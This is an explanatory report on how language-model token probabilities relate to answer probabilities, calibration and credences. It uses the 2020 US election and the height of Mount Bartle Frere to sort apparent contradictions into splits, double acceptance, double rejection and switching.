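# When a language model gives high probability to contradictory answers to one factual question

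## How a language model's probabilities become the probability of an answer

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which text is likely to follow a given text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. For some factual questions, a model gives high probability to answers that cannot all be true. When asked who won an election, it may divide its probability between two candidates, or give a higher probability to one candidate under one wording and to the other under a different wording. Whether such a model believes or knows anything about the election is a question for both philosophy and engineering, but it helps to know first what its probabilities refer to.

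One example is the 2020 US presidential election, in which Joe Biden beat Donald Trump. The probabilities given for this example throughout the report are invented for illustration.

### From tokens to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the typical length of a token as three or four characters, though common words often get their own token. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities sum to one and are called the next-token distribution. To produce an answer, software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that ends the answer.

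The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. For an answer s made of tokens s₁, s₂, …, sₙ after a prompt x:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?" and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.30 as the first token, "Biden" 0.95 after "Joe", and the end token 0.95 after "Joe Biden" (all numbers here are invented). The complete answer "Joe Biden" then has probability 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.27. If "Donald" has probability 0.40 as the first token, and "Trump" and the end token each get 0.95 in turn, "Donald Trump" has probability of about 0.36.

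Only the first factor has much to do with the election. "Biden" and "Trump" each get a probability of 0.95 because they follow "Joe" and "Donald". Anyone who looked only at the surnames would wrongly report a contradiction.

This product is the answer probability, the probability that a model produces a particular answer after a particular prompt. A single run cannot end in two different complete answers, so the answer probabilities after one prompt sum to at most one, and two different answers cannot both have probabilities above 0.5. A model split evenly between the two men, with no probability on any other answer, gives each 0.5.

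This limit does not apply across separate questions. "Did Joe Biden win the 2020 election?" and "Did Donald Trump win the 2020 election?" are two prompts, and the model computes a new distribution for each. It could give "yes" a probability of 0.80 after the first and 0.70 after the second (these numbers are also invented). Each distribution sums to one over its own possible continuations, but the calculation does not require the two "yes" probabilities to be consistent with each other. So "high probability for both" can describe two different kinds of conflict, either two large shares of one distribution or a majority in each of two distributions.

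### Four ways to obtain a probability

Li, He and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Calibration* that a language model "has no single probability for an answer". People report at least four numbers as the probability of an answer such as "Biden won".

Multiplying token probabilities, as above, gives the probability that the model will produce exactly that answer string. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities, because every further token multiplies the total by a number below one. Many researchers therefore average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of adding them up. Farquhar and colleagues use this correction but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) point out the deeper problem in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* that the figure expresses confidence in how a claim is worded, not in the claim itself.

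Another way to estimate an answer's probability is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answer appears. This needs no access to the model's internal numbers, which companies do not always release. The result depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before software draws from it. At temperature 1, the draws follow the model's own probabilities, and an answer's frequency approaches its probability as the number of samples grows. At lower temperatures, high-probability answers appear more often than the model's own probabilities imply. The estimate is also noisy when there are few samples. If an answer has a true probability of one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten samples and about 7 with fifty.

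One can instead state an answer and ask the model whether it is true. The yes-probability is the probability that the model replies "yes", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" sum to one. If "yes" gets 0.48, "no" gets 0.32 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the yes-probability is 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. The best-known version is in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gave to option (A). With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be near 50% and was a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. It improved when the prompt contained examples, and on short-answer questions also when the prompt contained several of the model's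 other attempts at the same question.

The last number is stated confidence, which the model writes out as "90%" or "almost certain" when someone asks how sure it is. Of the four numbers, only this one is produced as text for the reader. The model draws the tokens in "90%" from a next-token distribution, as it does all others, and no step copies the answer probability into them. Readers can easily mistake stated confidence for a report of the other three numbers.

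Yes-probabilities and stated probabilities can err in opposite directions, even when the model and the questions are the same. Li and colleagues obtained both from Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights are public. They asked whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not apply, so the two probabilities should sum to one. The sum of the yes-probabilities fell short of one by 0.26 on average, while the sum of the stated probabilities exceeded it by 0.05.

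The probability a model states for an event can differ from the probability it gives to the words that describe the event. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) tested twelve pairs of models on simple chance events. When asked for the probability that a fair die lands on a given face, models could answer one sixth. But when given an unfinished sentence in which the die "lands on face", they put far too much probability on 1. The results can differ because the question calls for a fraction that is common in textbooks, while the unfinished sentence calls for a digit.

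Stated confidence may track whether a model will commit to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence, then later decide whether to submit the answer or abstain. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, he scored each confidence measure by how often it ranked a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Probabilities from the answer tokens scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and stated percentages between 0.51 and 0.68. In most tests, however, the stated percentages predicted the later decision to submit considerably better than they predicted correctness. In one test, a model wrote "100" more than 98% of the time, so its stated percentages rarely distinguished one answer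 from another.

A low string probability may reflect unusual wording, a yes-probability depends on how the question describes the claim, and a probability the model states can track its willingness to submit the answer, so nothing here singles out one of them as the correct measure. Two of these measures can differ about Biden even if the model hasn't given incompatible answers to any single question.

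### One meaning, many strings

"Biden" and "Joe Biden" are the same answer to the election question, but they are different strings, so the model divides the answer's probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 ranked "Canada" first. The rare spelling ranked lower because most of the probability went to other spellings of the same country.

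Here is the full (invented) distribution for the election question:

| Complete answer | Answer probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Donald Trump" | 0.36 | Trump |
| "Joe Biden" | 0.27 | Biden |
| "Biden" | 0.25 | Biden |
| "Trump" | 0.03 | Trump |
| Everything else | 0.09 | Various |

Adding the probabilities of the strings that name each man gives 0.27 + 0.25 = 0.52 for Biden, the correct answer, and 0.36 + 0.03 = 0.39 for Trump. The most probable single string is Trump's full name, so a researcher who compared only the two full names would conclude that the model favours Trump.

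The 0.09 in the last row will contain longer phrasings of both answers, but it is too small to change the result. By the test in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), competition between strings cannot change the winner if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. The gap between the two full names is 0.09 and 0.37 lies elsewhere, so that ranking could change. After grouping, the gap is 0.13 and only 0.09 is unaccounted for, so Biden stays ahead.

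One remedy is to list the options in the prompt and have the model answer with a letter, so that each answer is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues consider this crucial, because otherwise the probability is split between "Washington" and every longer description of George Washington. But this turns an open question into a multiple-choice one.

For open questions, Farquhar and colleagues group the answers by meaning after the fact. They draw ten answers from the model, then use a second language model to check, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other in the context of the question. Answers that do so go into one group. The probability of a group c is the sum over its strings, and the spread over groups is the semantic entropy:

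SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x)

Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing, and about 0.69 when two meanings have probability one half each. With "everything else" as a single third group, the election example gives −(0.52 ln 0.52 + 0.39 ln 0.39 + 0.09 ln 0.09), or about 0.92. The same calculation on the five rows of the table, without grouping, gives 1.39. The difference comes from variation in wording, and the remaining 0.92 comes mostly from uncertainty about who won. If a model writes "Joe Biden" 55% of the time and "Biden" the other 45%, its entropy over strings is about 0.69, but its semantic entropy is zero because both answers mean the same thing.

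Grouping answers by meaning makes entropy better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.69 for entropy over strings and 0.70 for P(True). The method still depends on a judgement about which answers mean the same thing. In one published example, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups and so counted a harmless difference in precision as uncertainty. It also cannot detect a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

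### Calibration and training

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are true, averaged over many questions. About 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% should be correct. A calibrated model can therefore split its probability between Biden and Trump, giving the more probable answer 0.52, provided that it is right on about 52% of the questions where its top answer gets that probability. Calibration also doesn't require the probabilities for one question to be consistent with each other. Li and colleagues note that a calibrated system could still give 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Those probabilities are incoherent, which matters if one wants to treat them as credences (degrees of belief).

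Whether a model is calibrated depends a good deal on its training, which has two stages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which a base model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text. The base model only predicts text, so its probability for "Donald Trump" after the election question is a prediction about how a document containing that question continues, and documents contain errors, jokes and quotations. The second stage turns the base model into a post-trained model by training it to answer as an assistant, often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks prefer.

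The first stage favours calibration because miscalibration makes predictions worse. Suppose a base model puts 70% on its most probable meaning in a class of questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% would improve its predictions, and training should make such an easy improvement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument. The paper proves only part of it, but in more than 650 experiments nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated at the level of meaning, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Reinforcement learning has no such pressure to match probabilities to frequencies. It tends to concentrate probability on whatever earned the most reward. Kadavath and colleagues observed this in their own post-trained models, though raising the temperature to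 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration in those models.

Post-training does not necessarily ruin calibration. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that training on example answers followed by reinforcement learning improved calibration on trivia questions, while either step alone made it worse. Nakkiran and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model post-trained only on examples stayed fairly well calibrated. The effect evidently depends on the training recipe, so knowing only that a model was post-trained tells us very little about its calibration.

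### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write a stretch of reasoning before the final answer, and this complicates every reading of a single token. Directly after the question, the next-token distribution covers the first word of the reasoning, perhaps "The" or "Let", and holds no direct reading for Biden or Trump. After the reasoning, the distribution depends on what the model has just written. The answer probability proper is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might have produced:

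P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(answer | question, r)

In an invented example, six in ten of a model's reasoning texts conclude that the answer is Biden and four in ten that it is Trump. After each text, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the name that the text reached. Any single run therefore shows near-certainty, but the answer probability of Biden, averaged over all the reasoning texts, is about 0.60.

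*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that once the reasoning named an answer, the probabilities of the final answer token were significantly biased. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, suggests that agreement among repeated samples may avoid this problem. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings but improved the calibration of agreement in all sixteen comparisons. For mathematics, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) got lower calibration error by combining token probabilities over the whole reasoning text than by using those of the answer alone, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

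Repeated sampling is the safer choice for such models, but it has its own bias. On grade-school arithmetic with written reasoning, Nakkiran and colleagues found base models whose most frequent answer was almost always correct but made up only a weak plurality of the samples, so its frequency understated its reliability. They attribute this to a model's inability to predict its own final answer before working through the problem. The effect is probably smaller for a question such as who won an election, which depends more on recall than on reasoning.

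## Which conflicts between answers are real contradictions

Suppose a researcher asks a model about the 2020 election twenty times and gets "Biden" eleven times, "Trump" eight times and no name once. The two names contradict each other only if they answer the same question, about the same time and in the same sense, and at most one of them can be true. A loosely worded question can have several true answers, and a model that spreads its probability over them has made no mistake.

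### Answers that only seem to conflict

In each row of this table, both answers can be right:

| Question | Two answers | Why they are compatible |
|---|---|---|
| "Who won the US presidential election?" | Biden, Trump | The question gives no year. Biden won in 2020, Trump in 2016 and 2024. |
| "Who won Maine in 2020?" | Joe Biden, Susan Collins | The question names no office. Biden won the state's presidential vote and Collins its Senate seat. |
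| "Who is the US president?" | Biden, Trump | Each answer is true at some dates and false at others. |
| "Where was Barack Obama born?" | Hawaii, Honolulu | Honolulu is in Hawaii. |
| "Who came first in the 2016 US presidential election?" | Hillary Clinton, Trump | Clinton won the popular vote and Trump the electoral vote. |

The last row depends on how the United States elects its presidents. The winner is the candidate with a majority in the Electoral College, where each state has a set number of votes, so a candidate can get the most votes nationwide and still lose, as Clinton did in 2016. Biden led in both counts in 2020, so this ambiguity doesn't make "Trump" a correct answer about that year.

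Answers at different levels of detail also follow a different rule when someone asks a separate yes-or-no question about each. Anyone born in Honolulu was born in Hawaii, so "Obama was born in Hawaii" must be at least as probable as "Obama was born in Honolulu". For example, a model could give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for Hawaii and 0.7 for Honolulu without contradiction, even though these add up to 1.6. Giving 0.7 for Hawaii and 0.9 for Honolulu would be inconsistent.

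A user can also ask for something other than the truth. If the user asks for the opening of a novel in which Trump won the 2020 election, "Trump won" is part of the story and doesn't contradict "Biden won" as an answer to a factual question. The same is true if the user asks the model to imitate someone who disputes the result.

The obvious way to check whether two answers really contradict each other is to ask a more precise question. If a model gives Biden 0.50 and Trump 0.45 for "Who won the election?" but gives Biden 0.97 for "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?" (all invented numbers), the missing year probably caused most of the disagreement. This isn't certain, because rewording a question can change a model's probabilities even when the meaning stays the same.

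### Splits

In a split, a model's distribution over answers to a single prompt gives substantial probability to each of two incompatible answers. For example, when asked "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?", a split model might give Biden 0.55, Trump 0.40 and all other answers 0.05. These figures are invented, and they group differently worded answers by meaning. There is no agreed threshold for "substantial", but it clearly includes 0.40 and excludes a fraction of one percent.

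A split is ordinary uncertainty. The three numbers sum to one, and anyone unsure which of two things happened has to put some probability on each. A weather forecaster who gives a 55% chance of rain and a 45% chance of a dry day is not contradicting herself.

The texts the model produces can still contradict each other. If software draws answers at temperature 1, two people who ask the same question have a 2 × 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.44 chance of getting answers that name different men. Each answer may read as a flat statement, since "Donald Trump won the election" doesn't show that the model gave it a probability of only 0.40. At temperature zero, where software always takes the most probable token, everyone could get the same name, which would hide the model's uncertainty from users without reducing it.

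Reasoning before the answer can also hide a split, because the model may end each run by giving nearly all the probability to one man. But all the runs answer the same prompt, so it is still a split if they end with different winners.

A split can still be a large error. The result of the 2020 election is thoroughly documented, and a model that gives the loser a probability of 0.40 is far off. But a badly informed person could make the same error and still have consistent beliefs.

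### Double acceptance and double rejection

Double acceptance needs at least two prompts. Asked separately about two incompatible claims, the model gives each a yes-probability or a stated confidence above one half. Suppose the yes-probability is 0.9 for "Joe Biden won the 2020 election" and 0.7 for "Donald Trump won the 2020 election" (invented). The two men could not both have won, so the probability that one or the other won is the sum of the two separate probabilities, and no probability can exceed one:

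P(Biden won) + P(Trump won) = P(Biden or Trump won) ≤ 1

Here the probabilities add up to 1.6. If the 0.9 is right, Trump's probability can be at most 0.1. Uncertainty about the election can't justify both numbers, because it would lower at least one of them.

Two probabilities above one half always break this rule, but a pair can also break it when the model accepts only one of the claims. For example, yes-probabilities of 0.9 for Biden and 0.3 for Trump sum to 1.2, which is more than 1. Counting only the pairs in which the model accepts both claims therefore misses some of the inconsistency.

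In double rejection, a model gives both a claim and its negation a yes-probability or stated confidence below one half. In an invented example, a model gives 0.3 to "Biden won the 2020 election" and 0.4 to "Biden did not win the 2020 election". Exactly one of these is true, so the probabilities should sum to one, but they sum to 0.7. The definition requires a negation because low probabilities for two rival answers can be reasonable. If a model gave 0.3 to one candidate and 0.4 to another in an election with a strong third candidate, the remaining 0.3 could belong to the third.

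Double rejection is easy to produce by accident. The yes-probability leaves out every reply except "yes" and "no", so it can reflect only a small part of the distribution. If a hypothetical model gives "yes" 0.03, "no" 0.07 and replies that decline to answer 0.90, the yes-probability is 0.3. Two such results look like double rejection even though the model would nearly always decline to answer. Negative questions in English can also cause this because they are ambiguous. "No" in reply to "Did Biden not win?" can mean that he didn't win or that he did. Asking whether the statement "Biden did not win" is true or false avoids the ambiguity.

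Double acceptance and double rejection both break the rules of probability if the numbers are the model's credences, meaning how likely it takes each claim to be. The next section discusses whether they can be read that way.

### Switching

In switching, a model strongly favours one answer under one wording or context and an incompatible answer under another. Suppose a model gives Biden a probability of 0.95 and Trump 0.05 when asked "Who won the 2020 US presidential election?", but gives Biden 0.10 and Trump 0.90 when asked "Which candidate won the US presidential race in 2020?" (invented figures). Each distribution sums to one and has a clear favourite.

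This case is harder to judge because each probability is conditional on a different prompt. The axioms of probability allow P(Trump | first prompt) to be 0.05 and P(Trump | second prompt) to be 0.90, just as the chance of rain can be low given a clear sky and high given a dark one. The two election answers contradict each other only if we also assume that the difference between the prompts has no bearing on who won.

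Double acceptance also needs this premise, since "Did Biden win?" and "Did Trump win?" are different prompts. But those prompts differ only in the name, and someone asking whether Trump won is hardly evidence that he did. With switching, the prompts can differ in any way, so each pair needs checking.

Two answers that seem to conflict are sometimes both correct because they answer different questions. The correct answer to "Who won Pennsylvania in the 2020 presidential election?" is Biden, but the correct answer to "Who was ahead in Pennsylvania on election night in 2020?" is Trump, who led until officials had counted more of the postal votes. Likewise, if a prompt includes an article and the question is who won "according to the article", the correct answer is whoever the article names, even if the article is wrong.

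If the question is the same, the context may still have given the model a reason to change its answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how good the reason would have to be:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence would be if Trump had won than if Biden had. In the invented example, the odds on Trump rise from 0.05 / 0.95 (1 to 19) to 0.90 / 0.10 (9 to 1), which requires a likelihood ratio of 171.

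Changing "election" to "race" has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because who won doesn't affect which word people choose, so the model's probabilities should barely move. If the second prompt instead included certified results showing that Trump won, a ratio of 171, which is enough to move a probability from 0.05 to 0.90, might be reasonable, since such documents rarely name the wrong winner. Harder cases fall between these two, such as a user who writes, "I'm sure Trump won in 2020. Who won?" A person's claim is normally some evidence that it's true, but a great many people have made this one in a world where Biden won, so it can't be anywhere near 171 times more probable if Trump had won. A model that moved from 0.05 to 0.90 because of that remark would have switched without a good reason.

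The calculation assumes that the model's probabilities are about the election. If they are instead predictions of text, a user's remark can help predict the next words while providing very little evidence about the vote. Switching answers is most clearly a contradiction when the question is the same, the context is irrelevant to the answer, and the model is supposed to be giving the truth in both cases.

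### The height of Mount Bartle Frere

Measured probabilities are available for a less famous fact, the height of the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Hiking the World's *Hiking Mount Bartle Frere* (2022), a walker's blog, explains that a survey in July 2016 lowered the official height of Mount Bartle Frere from 1,622 metres to 1,611.2. Many websites still give the old figure, including Tropical Tourism North Queensland's visitor page *Mt. Bartle Frere*.

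These are incompatible answers to the question of how high the mountain is above sea level. The official height fell by eleven metres in 2016 because surveyors measured the mountain more accurately, not because it shrank. The figure of 1,622 is correct only as an answer to a different question, such as what the official height was in 2010.

The survey record also contains a third height, which is correct. The Queensland Department of Resources' *Survey Control Mark Report* (2024) lists the mark on the south peak at 1,611.204 metres above the Australian Height Datum, the national reference level for heights above the sea, and 1,673.537 metres above the ellipsoid, the smooth mathematical surface that satellite positioning uses to approximate the shape of the Earth. A model that sometimes gave one of these heights and sometimes the other would look more inconsistent than a model that alternated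 between 1,611 and 1,622 metres, but the first model's answers could both be right.

*Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*, an article from around the start of 2025, tested several models that are now old with the unfinished sentence "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is". GPT-2, the oldest, continued it with "about 1,000 metres". The article first gives token probabilities for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model that OpenAI already labelled as legacy. After writing "1" and a comma, this model gave 75.29% probability to the token "611" and 23.68% to "622".

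Both percentages are conditional on the "1," before them, so they are not the probabilities of the full answers. But the two heights share that opening, so if their endings are about equally likely, the correct height is about 3.2 times as probable as the outdated one.

This is a split as defined above, because in response to a single prompt the model gave 75% to one height, 24% to an incompatible one, and about 1% to everything else. A model that divides its probability this way treats the two heights as alternatives, so the percentages don't support the article's description of such a model as "believing both to be simultaneously true yet also contradictory". Finding double acceptance would require asking about each height separately and getting a "yes" to both.

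The same sentence produced almost no split in GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, which gave 99.3% to "611" and 0.7% to "622". Of 500 answers sampled at temperature 1, 494 had the correct height and six had the old one. At a probability of 0.7%, we would expect three or four with the old height, so six is within the range of chance.

Adding the line "There is $1,622 in my bank account." before the sentence raised the probability of "622" to 67.9% and lowered that of "611" to 32.1%. The odds for the outdated height, 1,622, rose from 1:142 to about 2:1, a likelihood ratio of 300. The true ratio is 1, because a bank balance doesn't depend on the height of the Queensland mountain. ChatGPT, running the same model, answered 1,622 and remarked that the two numbers matched perfectly.

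GPT-4o switched answers here without a reason, though 67.9% is a modest majority and it is debatable whether that counts as strongly favouring 1,622. The shift makes some sense as a prediction of text, because a number that has just appeared on a page often appears again, but it makes no sense as an estimate of the mountain's height. The author expected that $100,000 in the bank would not have led the model to answer 100,000 metres, because an irrelevant number can shift the model only towards an answer that already has some probability. That seems plausible, but the article reports no test of it.

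Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro passed the bank-account test when it gave the height of Mount Bartle Frere as 1,611 metres and described 1,622 as an older figure that a more recent survey had replaced. But when asked for a table of the Australian states with their areas and maximum elevations, the same model listed the mountain at 1,622. Mount Bartle Frere is Queensland's highest mountain, so both prompts asked for the same number, and a request for a table gives no reason to prefer the old survey. This looks like a clearer case of switching than the bank balance, but the evidence is weaker because the article shows only single replies from Gemini and no probabilities. The two replies could also come from a model that divided its probability between the two heights under either prompt.

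In one reply, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, gave 1,622 as the mountain's officially recognised height and 1,611 as a figure that some sources cite. The reply was wrong about which figure is official, but it wasn't contradictory, because a reply can mention a second figure without presenting it as correct. All of these models are several generations old, and current ones may answer differently.

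### A name in one run and no answer in another

People also report inconsistency when a chatbot answers a question once and declines it the next time. The chatbot on the US government's website America.gov did this in September 2026 when asked who won the 2020 election. TheWrap's *Trump's New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* reports that it first said Biden had won, by 306 electoral votes to 232, then began refusing the question while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) likewise reports that some users got answers and others got refusals.

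A refusal contains no claim about who won, so it can't contradict "Biden". The change from answering to refusing also may not have come from the model. Realitatea's *Robotul guvernamental american nu mai răspunde la întrebări despre alegerile din 2020*, a Romanian news report, cites AFP as saying it was hard to establish whether the government had changed the chatbot's settings. TheWrap reports that the site uses technology from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, so even if the chatbot had named Biden to one user and Trump to another, one would have to rule out that two different models had answered before concluding that one model had contradicted itself.

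In August 2025, users reported that OpenAI's newly released gpt-oss-20b had wrongly named Biden as the winner of the 2024 election, in which Trump beat Kamala Harris. In other runs, the model declined to answer or pointed out that its training data ended before the vote. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives June 2024 as the end of the training data. Biden was still running for re-election then and withdrew in July. The model could not have learned the result from its training data, so the right answer without a web search was "I don't know."

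The reports describe a false answer that appears in some runs and not in others. This is not a split between incompatible answers. Suppose 40% of the runs name Biden, 55% decline and 5% do something else (invented figures). Almost all the probability given to any winner goes to Biden. It would be a split if a substantial share of the runs had named Trump or Harris. It is not switching either, because that requires an incompatible answer under the other wording or context.

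The runs may have had different prompts, even if users typed the same question. Software usually places a system message, which contains instructions and background facts, before the user's words. In OpenAI's published format for the gpt-oss models, this message includes the knowledge cutoff and the current date. A model with both dates in its prompt has good reason to decline a question about November 2024. Programs that omit or alter these lines weaken that reason.

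Evidence from other OpenAI models suggests that such a line matters, though it comes from forum posts. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on the company's behalf confirms that OpenAI adds a sentence about the cutoff for GPT-4o mini, because the model makes more mistakes about events of the last year without it. A wrong cutoff can also do harm. Users in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a thread about a 2026 model, found a cutoff of June 2024 in the system prompt. One reported that the model would not "state reliably" anything later than that, while another had obtained news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. So a model that cites its cutoff when refusing to answer may still have the answer.

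One user of gpt-oss-20b shared a conversation that comes closer to a contradiction. The model's first answers were consistent with its training cutoff, but under further questioning it answered that Biden had won in 2024. When the user objected that Biden hadn't run, it answered that he had, which was true as far as its training data went. Near the end, its replies included statements that the election came after its cutoff and that it didn't know who had won, but they still named Biden as the winner.

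Even "Biden won in 2024" and "I don't know who won in 2024" could both have been true, if Biden had won and the model had no record of it. Asserting both together is still a mistake, because it means claiming something while denying any basis for the claim. G. E. Moore pointed out the same absurdity in saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is", although it can rain without the speaker believing it. To find out whether gpt-oss-20b also gave high probability to incompatible claims about 2024, one would have to ask it separately whether Biden won and whether Trump won, with the same system message each time, and compare the two probabilities of "yes".

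## Whether the probabilities are degrees of belief that must be coherent

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election, and 0.7 when asked whether Donald Trump won it. If these probabilities are degrees of belief, the model has incoherent opinions about the election. If they only predict the next word, there may be nothing wrong with them, since "yes" can be a likely continuation of both questions.

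The objection to calling a language model's probabilities credences is that they measure how likely each token is to come next, whereas a credence measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, such as that Biden won. A model that gives "time" a probability of 0.99 after "Once upon a" is at most confident about how stories begin.

The probabilities of whole sentences aren't coherent as credences either. "Biden won or he didn't" can't be false, so by the rules of probability it should have a credence of 1. But hardly anyone writes that sentence, so a model will give the string a probability close to zero. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicts from such mismatches that a bookmaker could offer a language model bets that the model would lose whatever happens. One could just as well conclude that string probabilities shouldn't be treated as credences.

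### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, try to get from tokens to propositions by way of a question. They ask the model whether a proposition p is the case and look at how likely it is to agree. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection, and they arrive at their formula by correcting two simpler ones. Here is an invented distribution of replies to "Is it the case that Joe Biden won the 2020 US presidential election?":

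| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Other ways to agree, such as "Indeed" | 0.13 |
| "No" | 0.05 |
| Other ways to disagree, such as "Never" | 0.02 |
| Hedged replies, such as "Probably" | 0.10 |
| Replies that avoid the question | 0.20 |

The simplest proposal is that the model's credence in p is the probability of "yes", here 0.50. This is too low because a model can agree in other words. One could force it to choose between "yes" and "no", either with an instruction or by discarding all other tokens, but then the number would describe an altered prompt or an altered model. Hofweber and colleagues prefer to leave both alone and add up the probabilities of all the ways to agree, including phrases of several tokens. They call the sum as(p), for assent:

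as(p) = Σ P(s | "Is it the case that p?"), over all replies s that assent

In the example, as(p) is 0.50 + 0.13 = 0.63. That is still too low, because some of the probability goes to replies such as "As an AI language model, I can't discuss elections", which reveal nothing about p. A model that avoided nine questions in ten could never have a credence above 0.1, even in the proposition that Paris is in France. The last step is therefore to compare agreement only with disagreement. With ds(p) as the same sum over all replies that dissent, here 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, the formula is:

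cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)) = 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.90

If the same question about Trump gives 0.42 for assent and 0.18 for dissent, the model's credence that Trump won is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. The yes-probability is a shortcut that counts only the words "yes" and "no". For Biden, it gives 0.50 / 0.55, or about 0.91, instead of 0.90. We would have to test a real model to find out how well the shortcut works for it.

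The formula produces a number for every proposition that can be put in a question, but the claim that this number measures strength of belief has less support. Hofweber and colleagues find it natural that greater confidence in p makes "yes" more probable, all things being equal, but they don't argue for it at length. They also say that a strongly held belief is harder to give up in light of new evidence, which can be tested. In one test, an irrelevant line about a bank balance switched GPT-4o from the correct height of Mount Bartle Frere to the outdated one. The test measured token probabilities, not credences calculated with the formula, but it suggests that a model's high probabilities can change more easily than strong beliefs should. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the strength of a belief and its stability as separate quantities. On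 that view, a model could hold a strong belief that is still easy to change.

### Problems with the formula

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, construct essentially the same ratio and reject it. Their first objection is that it leaves out hedged replies, such as "probably" and "unlikely", along with replies that avoid the question. The reason for leaving out the latter is that they express no attitude to p, but hedged replies do express one.

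The formula can give a badly wrong credence. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01, "probably not" 0.90 and everything else 0.07 (invented numbers). The formula then gives a credence in "yes" of 0.02 / 0.03, or about 0.67, even though the model replies "probably not" 90% of the time.

Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges so that they can test whether a model's hedges match its credences, for example whether it says "I am certain" only when its credence is very high. If the hedges helped determine the credence, the test would no longer be independent. This is a fair reason, but it doesn't make the 0.67 more believable. The formula seems safe only where plain assent and dissent account for most of the replies. There is also no obvious way to repair it, since one would have to combine a probability of 0.70 for "yes" with a probability of 0.12 for "probably", a word that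 already expresses a degree of confidence.

Their second complaint is that the formula's wording, "Is it the case that p?", is arbitrary. A model can give different probabilities of "yes" to "Did Biden win?" and "Is it true that Biden won?", although the two questions mean the same thing. The choice of wording matters a great deal for a model whose answer changes with it. If the model's probability of "yes" is 0.95 for "Is it the case that Biden won?" and 0.10 for "Is it true that Biden won?" (invented numbers), the formula gives a credence of 0.95 and leaves out the conflicting answer.

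One way to handle the wording problem is to treat the reply to any single prompt as an imperfect measurement. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) puts many different prompts to a model about each case and tests whether one hidden number per case is enough to reconstruct the replies. If it is, the model acts as if it had a belief of that strength, but no single number will fit replies that are too inconsistent. For highly capable models in the decision problems tested, one number worked well enough for the paper to conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting what they do. This approach is better than relying on one chosen question, though it means that whether a model has a credence must be tested for each case. A model whose answers about the 2020 election switch sharply between prompts might have no credence about the election, even if it has credences about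 most other things.

The paper also found that stated probabilities measured the hidden number relatively well, especially in capable models. This needn't conflict with Kumaran's result that stated percentages track a model's willingness to submit an answer more than the answer's correctness, because a good measure of what someone believes may not be a good guide to what is true.

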